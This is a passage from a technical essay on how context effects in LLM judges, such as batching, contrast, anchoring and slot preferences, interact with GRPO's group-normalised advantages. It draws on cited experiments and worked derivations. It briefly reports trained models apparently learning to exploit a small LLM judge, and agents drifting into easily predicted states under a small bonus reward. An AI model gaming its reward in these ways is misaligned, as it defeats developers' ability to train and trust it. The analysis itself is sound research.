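Flip rates don't show whether a batch makes a judge stricter or more generous. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, recorded both the flip rate and the direction of the changes. Researchers writing a systematic review must decide which of hundreds or thousands of published studies are relevant, and they increasingly use language models for a first pass. Hida and colleagues had GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B screen 6,642 titles and abstracts for five software engineering reviews, both one at a time and in batches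 of 20.

With batching, 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's decisions changed, depending on the review, as did 5.6–26.7% of Llama's. Some of GPT-5-mini's changes had nothing to do with batching. When its batch prompt included one more sentence, giving the true share of relevant studies, 0.9–9.3% of its decisions changed. The same sentence changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions, so the effect of batching on Llama is unlikely to be random noise.

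Whether batching made Llama accept more or fewer studies depended on how many were relevant. In the four reviews where at most 17.4% were relevant, batching raised the share Llama accepted by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the only review where about half (53%) were relevant, it lowered that share by 25.3 points. GPT-5-mini also accepted a smaller share in that review, by 11.0 points, but showed no clear pattern in the others.

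A contrast effect might produce this pattern. When few studies are relevant, the judge sees a borderline study alongside mostly irrelevant ones, which makes it look better than it would alone. When half are relevant, the judge compares it with more strong studies.

However, a judge that tended to accept a moderate number of items from every batch would behave in much the same way. That tendency would resemble the narrow bracketing that Simonsohn and Gino proposed for MBA interviewers. Hida and colleagues used one arrangement of batches and had only one balanced review, so they report the pattern but leave its cause open.

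In one review in their study, batching raised Llama's F2-score, a measure of accuracy that penalises missed studies more than false alarms, from 0.37 to 0.46. The score rose even though 85 decisions changed from right to wrong and only 29 changed from wrong to right. Llama found more of the relevant studies but also accepted many irrelevant ones.

### The same passages after good or poor ones

Judging identical items after neighbours of known quality shows the direction of a context effect more clearly. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this with search results. The models it tested are now old, but its design is the closest counterpart to the medical experiments in which doctors watched good or poor trainees before a borderline one.

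The passages came from a public test collection in which human assessors had rated each one from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (an exact answer). For each of ten queries, Chen and colleagues chose passages rated 2 and placed them after either a run of 3s or a run of 0s. They repeated this 20 times per query with different passages. The model scored the whole batch, and the researchers compared its scores for the passages at the end.

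The table gives those scores, averaged over the ten queries. "After good" means the preceding passages had human ratings of 3, and "after poor" means they had ratings of 0.

| Model | 4 passages after 4 good | 4 after 4 poor | 8 after 8 good | 8 after 8 poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
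| LLaMa2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

In both short and long batches, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa2-13B gave lower scores after good passages than after poor ones, which is a contrast effect. LLaMa2-70B showed this effect only in short batches. In long batches, its scores were very slightly higher after good passages, but the difference was barely significant, and I wouldn't read much into it.

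The effect also varied between queries. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4 gave higher scores after four good passages than after four poor ones.

Like the *JAMA* experiment, this one had no baseline to separate the effect of good neighbours from that of poor ones. Some of the shift could also have made the scores more accurate, since all the passages in a batch concern the same query. But GPT-4's scores were further from the human rating of 2 after good passages than after poor ones, although context may have affected the human ratings too.

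Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the design on 49 queries with GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models to see whether instructing a judge to adopt a personality would reduce the effect. For each setting, they took the absolute difference between the scores after good and poor passages, and reported how many times out of eight a personality made it smaller than it was under the ordinary prompt. They did not report the size of that difference under the ordinary prompt, and an absolute difference has no direction, so we can't tell from their results whether the newer Llama models show contrast, or how much.

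### Showing the judge an earlier score

In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The average estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Psychologists call this pull towards a number seen earlier anchoring. AI judges often see earlier scores too, for instance when they re-mark a revised answer.

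Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some prompts, they described the text as a revision and gave a "prior score", which they had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

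The scores moved towards the displayed number, as in assimilation, but the number may not be the only cause. In a closer analysis of GPT-4.1, the average score for a creative text was 5.00 without any history, 4.80 when the prompt only mentioned a revision, and 4.36 when it also gave a prior score. It made almost no difference whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the model may have reacted to being told that the text had failed before. For a second text, a summary, the new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. Every prior score was a failing one, so the experiment didn't test whether a high prior score would raise a judge's score.

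Their test with labels gives better evidence that the model is pulled towards a particular verdict. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. For 219 of the messages, the researchers showed it one of the two wrong labels, picked at random, as an earlier verdict. The model's agreement with that label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

All of this concerns an earlier score for the same text. In joint scoring, the earlier scores belong to other candidates, and a judge could treat them quite differently. The anchoring experiment shows that a written score can influence the next one, but not in which direction another candidate's score would shift it.

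### Showing the judge what others answered

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, kept an answer fixed and varied whether the judge could see other answers to the same question. They studied AI agents that discuss a question in a group. One agent answered, read the views of six named fictional people, and answered again. The six all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. A judge then rated the agent's final answer from 1 to 5, with or without seeing those views.

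On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to rate an answer higher when it appeared with correct views and lower when it appeared with wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed. On two other question sets, Mistral, Gemma and Llama showed the same patterns as on TruthfulQA, while Qwen's ratings shifted in the same direction as Mistral's.

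If we treat the six views as neighbours, Mistral's pattern resembles assimilation and the other four judges' pattern resembles contrast. But the agents had read the same views before giving their final answers, and wrong views often persuaded them, which complicates this comparison. On TruthfulQA, a separate classifier estimated that the average probability of an answer supporting the wrong claim rose from 14% with no other views to 33% when all six were wrong.

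A judge may rate such an answer higher because of a contrast effect or because six people agree. Guerra and colleagues' measure ignores whether the answer matches the views, so it can't distinguish between these causes.

### How this compares with people

People and models are most alike in showing contrast after a run of uniformly good or poor examples. Among the senior doctors in the *JAMA* experiment, the gap was 0.67 points, or 13% of their scale's range. In the short batches of search passages, it was also 13% of the range for the two LLaMa2 models, 16% for GPT-3.5 and 20% for GPT-4. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the effect was not obviously smaller in models.

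The evidence from people judging search results is divided, as it is for essays, gymnastics and diving. According to Chen and colleagues, Scholer and colleagues found in 2013 that human assessors rated later documents higher after a run of irrelevant ones. Shokouhi and colleagues found the opposite in 2015, with assessors rating a second document higher if the first was highly relevant.

The parallel between human raters and AI judges is looser for assimilation. Professional essay raters gave scores similar to those they had previously given other people's essays, whereas models are most clearly pulled towards an earlier verdict on the same text. Among the AI judges that saw other people's answers, only Mistral-7B consistently showed a pattern resembling assimilation.

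The essay raters worked through a random mixture of good and bad essays, and so did the models in Xie and Alanwar's experiment. That makes the experiment a natural place to look for assimilation in models, but its flip rates show only that a decision changed, not in which direction. The reordering experiments by Frohmann and colleagues have the same limitation. Because Xie and Alanwar's partitions were random, a researcher could easily test whether an item's verdict rises or falls with the human grades of the items before it, much as Radbruch and Schiprowski did for interviews. So far, we know that a typical mixed batch makes these judges inconsistent, but not whether they lean towards contrast or assimilation.

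Most of the items in these experiments were comments, reviews, abstracts, search passages and students' answers to various questions, not answers that one model had sampled for one prompt. The six views in the discussion experiment did answer a single question, but the researchers wrote them from templates.

Several answers from the same model to the same question would probably be more alike than the items in any of these tests. They would also contain more information about one another, since two solutions with different results can't both be right. That information could make comparison more useful, but the similarity could also put more candidates so close together that a small shift changes which one wins. We can't tell from the flip rates measured on unrelated comments which effect is larger.

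## What a shifted score does to a group-relative advantage

GRPO turns scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This calculation removes some context effects but preserves or amplifies others. To find out which, we can assume a judge makes one kind of error, put its scores into the formula and see what changes. This derivation can't show how often real judges make that error, but recent training experiments with deliberately noisy rewards test parts of the argument.

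Let $q_i$ be the score that answer $i$ deserves, $r_i$ the score it gets, $\bar{q}$ the mean of the deserved scores and $G$ the number of answers in the group. Our example is the four essays from the opening section, which deserve 9, 7, 5 and 3. With an error-free judge, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

### Derivation: a shift that the whole group shares

If something in the prompt makes the judge score every answer lower by the same amount $c$, so that $r_i = q_i - c$, the group's mean also falls by $c$. Each answer's distance from the mean and the group's standard deviation therefore stay the same. For example, scores of 7, 5, 3 and 1 give the same advantages as scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3.

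This works only if the scale has room for the shift. If the judge is 2 points too generous on a scale that ends at 10, the essays get 10, 9, 7 and 5. The best essay's advantage drops to +1.17 and the second-best's rises to +0.65. A shift can distort pass-or-fail rewards more. With a pass mark of 7, the two best essays pass and each has an advantage of +1. If the judge is one point too harsh, only the best essay passes, and the second-best's advantage falls from +1 to −0.58, the same as the worst essay's.

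The whole group must also share the shift. If a developer splits eight answers between two prompts and the judge is harsher in one of them, the four answers in that prompt get lower advantages relative to the other four.

### Derivation: contrast with the average of the others

Now suppose the judge lowers each score by some fraction $b$ of the other answers' average quality. That average is $(G\bar{q} - q_i)/(G-1)$, so

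$$r_i = q_i - b\,\frac{G\bar{q} - q_i}{G-1} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{G-1}\right) q_i - \frac{bG}{G-1}\,\bar{q}$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels. This leaves the deserved score times a positive constant, which only scales the gaps between answers. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that scaling, so the advantages are exactly those an error-free judge would give.

With $b = 0.5$, the essays get 6.5, 4.17, 1.83 and −0.5, so the gaps between them grow from 2 points to 2.33. Under Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation, every advantage becomes a sixth larger, and the model takes a larger step in the same direction. In a group of 64, the increase is less than 1%. Assimilation to the average makes $b$ negative and shrinks the gaps, but it doesn't change the ranking unless it is implausibly strong.

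In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that gives the same result and covers any reward that depends on the other answers in the group but not on their order. When training subtracts the group's mean, the expected update follows an answer's effect on its own reward minus $1/(G-1)$ times its total effect on the others' rewards. In the contrast example, a good answer lowers the others' rewards by a total of $b q_i$. Subtracting this negative effect adds $b/(G-1)$ to the answer's own weight, which is the stretch derived above.

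The theorem also shows which kind of comparison with the whole group does not cancel. Suppose a judge marks two answers down when they resemble each other, whatever their quality. In a group of two, both lose the same amount, so the effect cancels. In a larger group, an answer that resembles several others loses more than an unusual one. According to the theorem, 6/7 of the effect of resemblance on an answer's own reward remains in a group of eight. Training would then favour unusual answers, and reshuffling the prompt would not help, because the penalty does not depend on order.

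Gao and colleagues checked the theorem by enumerating every possible group for small sets of answers. They also trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four options with a bonus for diversity. In all 12 runs for which they had an exact prediction, the final probabilities were close to the predicted ones, and the absolute differences summed to at most 0.018 over the four options. The rewards came from formulas, not an LLM judge, so the experiment supports the algebra but doesn't show which comparisons a judge makes.

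### Derivation: contrast with the previous answer

The strongest effect among the German grant interviewers came from the candidate immediately before. A simple version for an LLM judge is

$$r_i = q_i - 0.5\,(q_{\text{previous}} - \bar{q})$$

where the first answer in the prompt gets the score it deserves. An answer loses half a point for each point by which its predecessor exceeds the group's mean, and gains as much for each point by which its predecessor falls short.

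Suppose the judge reads the essays in the order 3, 9, 7, 5. The 3 comes first and keeps its score. The 9 follows an essay 3 points below the mean of 6 and rises to 10.5. The 7 follows the 9 and falls to 5.5, and the 5 follows the 7 and falls to 4.5. The new scores have a mean of 5.875 and a standard deviation of 2.81, so the essay worth 7 has an advantage of −0.13, and training discourages it even though it is the second-best of the four. In the order 5, 7, 9, 3, the scores are 5, 7.5, 8.5 and 1.5, and the same essay has an advantage of +0.69.

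| Deserved score | No context effect | Order 3, 9, 7, 5 | Order 5, 7, 9, 3 | Mean advantage over all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +1.34 | +1.64 | +1.06 | +1.28 |
| 7 | +0.45 | −0.13 | +0.69 | +0.41 |
| 5 | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.23 | −0.41 |
| 3 | −1.34 | −1.02 | −1.53 | −1.28 |

The effect doesn't cancel because each answer has a different predecessor. But it does average out over random orders. An answer comes first with probability $1/G$, and otherwise each of the other answers is equally likely to precede it. Good answers therefore tend to follow slightly weaker ones, simply because an answer can't follow itself. The expected score is

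$$E[r_i] = q_i + \frac{0.5}{G}\,(q_i - \bar{q})$$

For the essays this gives 9.375, 7.125, 4.875 and 2.625. The ranking is right again and the gaps are an eighth wider. Averaging the scores over all orders and then computing the advantages gives exactly the values in the table's second column. Computing the advantages for each order and then averaging them gives the last column, which has the right ranking but slightly smaller values.

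A developer who has the judge read each group once gets the result for a single order, not either average. In six of the 24 orders, the 9 comes immediately before the 7, and in all six the 7 has a negative advantage. Random ordering makes such errors cancel over many groups, but they still add noise to any single update.

### Derivation: a preference for certain slots

If the judge adds an offset $s_k$ to the answer in slot $k$, and training subtracts only the mean, the advantage of answer $i$ is

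$$(q_i - \bar{q}) + (s_k - \bar{s})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average offset. In a random order, every answer is equally likely to occupy every slot, so the second bracket averages zero. The slot preference makes advantages more variable but favours no answer in the long run.

Dividing by the standard deviation weakens this result because the divisor also depends on the order. Suppose two answers deserve 7 and 6, and the judge gives the first slot 2 extra points. When the better answer comes first, the scores are 9 and 6. When it comes second, it gets 7 and the other gets 8. If training subtracts only the mean, the better answer's advantages are +1.5 and −0.5, which average to +0.5, the same advantage it would have without the extra points. With the division, any two different scores become +1 and −1, so the better answer gets +1 in one order and −1 in the other. The average is zero, and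 the model learns nothing about which answer is better. Larger groups keep more information, but the averages can still be wrong.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, make the general point that GRPO normalises each noisy group separately, so equal expected rewards need not produce equal expected advantages. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports a practical consequence for models that learn to predict the probability of uncertain yes-or-no events: GRPO made them highly overconfident. Proximal Policy Optimization and RLOO, which compares each reward with the mean of the others in the group, left them well calibrated. Neither method divides by the group's standard deviation.

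The size of the distortion is hard to guess from the group size. In the diversity experiment, Gao and colleagues calculated that a model trained with groups of four should end up assigning the best option a probability of 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. The model they trained with the division ended at 0.695. For groups of six, the two calculated values were almost identical.

Clipping can also keep opposite errors from cancelling, so errors that average zero in the advantages may still have a net effect on the model. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping stops an update from pushing a word's probability further once it has moved past a limit, typically about 20%. A large undeserved advantage may reach this limit while the smaller undeserved penalties that should offset it do not.

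In simulations, Gao and colleagues found this effect to be small. They proved that clipping doesn't change the points where the expected update is zero, so it doesn't add new points where training could settle. When they reused each sampled batch four times, the final probabilities differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.025 in total. With eight uses, the difference was at most 0.074, and the probabilities drifted towards fewer answers. Clipping was not the only possible cause, because reusing a finite batch also makes the model fit that batch's noise.

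### When the order is not random

All of this assumes that the order has nothing to do with the answers. Suppose the training software lists answers as the model finishes them. Short answers will usually come first, so a judge that scores early slots higher will in effect reward brevity. More training won't average this out, because short answers will keep getting the bonus. Sorting by length would tie the bonus to length more directly, and sorting by an earlier score would let that score affect the new one.

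Normalisation can turn a tiny preference of this kind into a strong incentive. Suppose four answers are equally good and the judge's offsets, from first slot to last, are +0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. Dividing by their standard deviation, 0.022, gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as for four essays scored 9, 7, 5 and 3. If the shortest answer always comes first, training pushes the model towards short answers as strongly as it would towards the essay scored 9.

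*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar failure in agents that take many steps, rarely succeed, and earn a small extra reward for accurate predictions. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed only in this small reward, and GRPO scaled those differences up to the size of a normal advantage. The agents settled into situations that were easy to predict. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation was enough to make the outcome benign instead of catastrophic. The extra reward was deliberate, unlike a slot preference, but the formula scales both in the same way.

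### Derivation: groups of nearly equal answers

Answers that one model samples for one prompt are often similar, and they may become more so as training goes on. Suppose each score is the deserved score plus an error with variance $\tau^2$, and the error is independent of quality. If the deserved scores in a group have variance $\sigma_q^2$, the group's scores have a variance of about $\sigma_q^2 + \tau^2$. The share that comes from quality is

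$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \tau^2}$$

Normalised advantages always have a variance of 1, so when the share due to quality falls, the share due to noise rises by the same amount. The table shows this for context noise with a standard deviation of half a point. The last column assumes that quality and noise both follow bell curves.

| Standard deviation of deserved scores | Share of variance from quality | Size of the noise in the advantage | Pairs of answers in the right order |
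|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 (the four essays) | 95% | 0.22 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.98 | 56% |

Dividing by the standard deviation scales quality and noise alike, so it doesn't make any ranking worse. It does harm by changing how much each group counts. Without the division, scores in the last row have a standard deviation of about 0.51, against 2.29 in the first, so a group of near-ties has less influence on the model. With it, both groups count equally, which raises the relative weight of the noisy, near-tied group about 4.5 times. *Plan-R1* (2025) likewise describes the division as weighting the whole group by one over its standard deviation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound for noisy rewards, in which halving the variance of the rewards doubles the minimum error in the update.

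Not every context effect grows in this way. If the judge contrasts each answer with the previous one, the modeled shift is proportional to a gap in quality, so it shrinks as the answers become more alike. In a large group, it accounts for about a fifth of the variance whether the answers differ by whole points or by tenths. A fixed preference for the first slot stays the same size, so it can dominate the variance when the answers are nearly tied.

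Xie and Alanwar estimate that context supplies 6–24% of the variance in scores, which gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be in training. If the share were 10%, context would account for 0.10 of the variance and everything else for 0.90. In a training group whose answers had only a tenth of the variance of the comments and student answers in that study, the 0.90 would shrink to 0.09. If context noise stayed the same, context would then supply 0.10 out of 0.19, or 53%. Nobody has measured whether the noise does stay the same, and the answers' similarity could change how the judge compares them.

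Judges that score each answer alone can have the same problem, although their noise has other sources. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored the same attempts at an open-ended task. For one example query, repeated scores of the same attempt varied about as much as scores of different attempts. They also report that as a model improves, the scores in a group can bunch into a range such as 0.8 to 0.9.

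*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the prediction about the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without it. The rewards came from a standard reward model, which gives finely graded but noisy scores. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval, a chat test judged by GPT-4o, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative writing test. With exact right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, the division made little difference.

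The derivation predicts this pattern, but other explanations remain. The division also changes the size of the update, so a different learning rate might have produced some of the same gain. The mathematics experiment differed in task as well as noise.

### Errors shared by a group and errors within it

If a common shift cancels and a shift within the group doesn't, errors that affect every answer together should do less damage than errors that affect answers separately. Plesner and colleagues ran an experiment that came close to testing this prediction. They trained models to write short Python programs, with three tests per problem and 16 programs per group. The reward was the share of tests passed. They corrupted the test results at random during training, then evaluated the trained models using the correct results.

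The scores in the table are from the end of training. Each is the average share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for badly formatted answers. The noise rate was 10% in every corrupted condition.

| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
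| All results for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

For both models, scores were lower when errors varied between programs in the same group. The expected reward for each program was the same in all four corrupted conditions, so the difference can't come from the average error rate. However, each figure comes from only one or two runs, and the gap for GLM4 is small in one comparison.

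Flipping all of a group's results reverses every advantage, whereas a common shift leaves the advantages unchanged. With a flip probability of $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, so at 20% noise it keeps its sign and 60% of its size. In the main experiment with Qwen3 8B, scores averaged over two late checkpoints stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than those differences; at 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

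The best score during training was 0.900 without noise, 0.817 at 40% noise and 0.599 at 50%. At 50% noise, the test results no longer favour correct programs, but the best score was still above the untrained model's 0.487. The noise did not affect the penalty for badly formatted answers, so the reward kept some useful information.

Random flips harm training less than errors that depend on the answer. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with LLM judges that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, even as the judge's scores kept rising. This looks like a model learning to exploit its judge, which could also happen when an answer's slot depends on its length. But each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in several ways, so the experiment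 doesn't show which errors caused the decline.

### Larger groups

A group's mean includes the answer being scored, so subtracting the mean leaves only $(G-1)/G$ of that answer's lead over the average of the others. That fraction is 75% in a group of four and 98% in a group of 64. It is the same for every answer in the group, so it affects only the size of the step. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a less regular correction, because an answer's own score also changes the standard deviation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SocialRL* that GRPO's finite-group correction shrinks as the group grows.

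Only some context effects shrink as the group grows. Contrast with the group average stretches the scores less in a larger group. But each answer still has only one predecessor, so the shift the predecessor causes is about as large in a group of 64 as in a group of four. A larger group reduces the effect of these shifts only because each update averages over more of them. A bonus or penalty for resemblance becomes stronger, at least when training subtracts only the mean. In a group of $G$ answers, the proportion left after subtraction is $(G-2)/(G-1)$, which rises from zero in a group of two to 98% in a group of 64. A larger group also means a longer prompt if the judge reads all the answers together, and the derivations don't cover how that affects the judge's accuracy.

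### Random rewards and clipping

If a judge's scores depended only on slot and the answers were ordered randomly, the rewards would be unrelated to the answers, and every answer's average advantage would be zero. Training on random rewards can still improve some models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

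Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. The upper limit lets an already likely word gain more probability than an unlikely one, which can strengthen behaviors the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often reasoned in code without running it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%, and such answers happened to be correct more often.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained the same model with random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of words and word fragments. They calculated that the correction from clipping was at most about a seventeenth the size of the unclipped update. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping did make the model's choices less varied. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) attributes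 this to the upper clipping limit and finds that the lower limit makes choices more varied.

Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for random rewards to encourage. If $n$ of a group's $G$ answers are correct, random rewards cost the correct ones an expected total advantage of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

before any division by the standard deviation. With 16 answers, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The formula helps explain why training is more stable for accurate models, but a smaller loss is not in itself a reason to improve.

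Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this account by training two versions of OLMo 2 on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of main training and the other from slightly later, after a stage with more specialised data had begun. When both were trained on answers from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one 4.5. When both were trained on answers from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. In each comparison, the same number of wrong answers got a reward by chance for both versions, so that number can't explain why one gained more. Individual runs varied widely, and one took the later version from 13.5% to 80%.

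Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can bring out an ability that the model already has but seldom uses, though the mechanism remains uncertain. Accuracy may therefore rise under a judge that reads the answers together even if the judge's scores contain little information about quality. To measure how much of the gain depends on the scores, a developer could train the same starting model again with the scores shuffled among the answers in each group.

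## Training runs in which a judge compares answers from the same group

Several teams have trained models with judges that compare the rollouts in a group. Their runs show what happens with real judges, whereas the derivations in the previous section assumed a particular error. But the teams were trying to improve their models rather than measure context effects, so most of their comparisons change several things at once.

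The systems differ mainly in which answers share a prompt. GRRM, a translation judge (Sen Yang and colleagues), reads the whole group at once, as does the judge in OpenPipe's *RULER*, a public tool for training AI agents. ArenaRL (Zhang and colleagues) runs a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons, and *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats such a tournament several times with new draws. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's models, describes comparing every pair. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares each answer with one member of the group, picked at random. *RankBuffer* places each answer on a scale of stored answers, then ranks those that land close together.

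| System | What the judge reads at once | What becomes the reward | Order of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRRM | The whole group of 4 | Scores from 0 to 10 | Not reported |
| RULER | The whole group, ideally 4–8 | Scores from 0 to 1 | No shuffling among the documented steps |
| ArenaRL | 2 answers | Final rank in the tournament | Both orders |
| Tournament-GRPO | 2 or 4 answers | Points over repeated tournaments | Shuffled before each round |
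| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 2 answers, for every pair | Combined scores | Judge's training recipe uses both orders |
| Writing-Zero | An answer and the reference | +1 for a win, otherwise −1 | Not reported |
| RankBuffer | Stored answers and one new one, then close rivals | Final rank | Stored answers run from worst to best |

### What a judge notices when it sees the answers together

A restaurant offer in Chinese shows why comparing answers can help a judge. The offer literally promises a "seven-five discount", meaning that customers pay 75% of the price. One candidate translation said "75% off" and another said "25% off". DeepSeek-R1 gave both 10 out of 10 when it scored them separately. When it read them together, it gave the incorrect "75% off" a score of 1 and the correct "25% off" a score of 10. Both translations are fluent, so the error is easy to miss until the two numbers appear side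 by side.

In another of Sen Yang and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored two translations separately, giving 5 points to one with invented content and 4 to a stiff but accurate one. When it scored them side by side, it gave them 2 and 8. Scoring them together corrected the ranking, although from the scores alone the accurate translation's four-point gain might look like a contrast effect.

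Judges also spread their scores out more when they compare answers. Depending on the test set, Gemini gave the top mark to 28–64% of translations when it scored them one at a time and to 22–40% when it scored them together. For DeepSeek-R1, the share fell from 19–47% to 3–13%.

Gemini's average ranking accuracy rose from 56.17% to 70.11%, and much of that gain comes from one of the six test sets, which covers idioms, slang and technical terms. For each sentence in it, the judge chooses between an expert's translation and the best of four attempts by a weaker model. Gemini's accuracy on this set rose from 51.26% to 88.89%. Its average on the other five rose from 57.2% to 66.4%.

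GRRM is a much smaller judge, based on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. It averaged 64.38%, compared with 48.56% for a pointwise generative judge with the same starting model. The comparison is confounded because Gemini, which supplied the training labels for both judges, scored the translations together for GRRM and separately for the pointwise judge. The pointwise judge therefore probably learned from less accurate labels.

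A third judge helps to separate the two factors. It is a standard reward model that sees one candidate at a time, but Sen Yang and colleagues derived its training pairs from Gemini's joint-scoring labels. It averaged 62.11% overall. Without the idiom test, it averaged 62.8% and GRRM averaged 62.5%, so it ranked ordinary translations as well as GRRM did. On the idiom test, GRRM did much better, with 73.93% against 58.84%.

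### Training on joint scores

The same team then used these judges to train a translation model, also based on Qwen2.5-7B. The model sampled four translations per sentence, the largest group size used to train GRRM. The table shows the quality of the trained model's translations, as scored by another model, gpt-oss-120b. BLEURT is an older automatic measure that compares a translation with a human reference.

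| Source of the reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 85.50 | 76.80 | 65.71 |
| Pointwise generative judge | 89.01 | 45.54 | 8.15 |
| Standard reward model | 88.86 | 76.99 | 64.93 |
| BLEURT | 88.21 | 85.52 | 82.00 |
| GRRM | 89.85 | 87.91 | 83.86 |

With the pointwise generative judge, training on translation into English went well, but training on translation into other languages collapsed because the model started answering in English regardless of the language requested. The judge penalised this too little, and its scores approached the maximum early in training. GRRM may have avoided the problem because a German translation next to three English ones makes the mistake obvious, but no experiment tested that explanation.

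Pointwise rewards don't always cause the collapse. BLEURT scores each translation separately, and the model trained on it did nearly as well as the one trained on GRRM. Sen Yang and colleagues also trained a version of the translation model that doesn't write out its reasoning. With the standard reward model, it scored 85.44 into Chinese and 78.21 into the European languages, compared with 85.19 and 78.88 with GRRM. Training with the pointwise generative judge failed again, with scores of 36.08 and 7.13. That judge seems to be the cause, possibly in part because of its labels.

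Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test GRRM on the same translations in a different order. In half of the training groups, the team added a human reference translation to the model's own attempts. If the reference was always in the same position, GRRM could have learned to favour that position. The paper doesn't say how the team ordered the candidates.

RULER applies joint scoring to agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The judge reads all the rollouts and writes a short explanation and a score for each, and GRPO uses the scores directly. OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight rollouts and warns that very large groups can confuse the judge. It reports that models trained this way slightly outperformed models trained on hand-written reward functions in three of four tasks.

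In a worked example, a judge sees three answers to a request for a joke, ordered from best to worst, and scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. These scores match the jokes' quality, but a judge that just scored earlier answers higher could have produced them too.

A context effect can change a GRPO update without changing the ranking of the answers, because normalising the scores in each group preserves the relative sizes of the gaps. OpenPipe also argues that normalisation makes only the relative rankings matter, which is therefore not quite right. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, give the middle answer an advantage of zero. If its score rises to 0.8, the ranking stays the same but its advantage becomes +0.56.

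### Why pairs remove one problem and leave another

A judge that reads only two answers at a time is less exposed to contrast. Suppose it lowers each score by a fraction $b$ of the other answer's quality. Answers of quality $q_i$ and $q_j$ then get scores that differ by

$$(q_i - b q_j) - (q_j - b q_i) = (1+b)(q_i - q_j)$$

For any positive $b$, the better answer still wins, but by too large a margin. This kind of contrast therefore doesn't affect a system that uses only the winner. However, a slot preference can change the winner when two answers are close.

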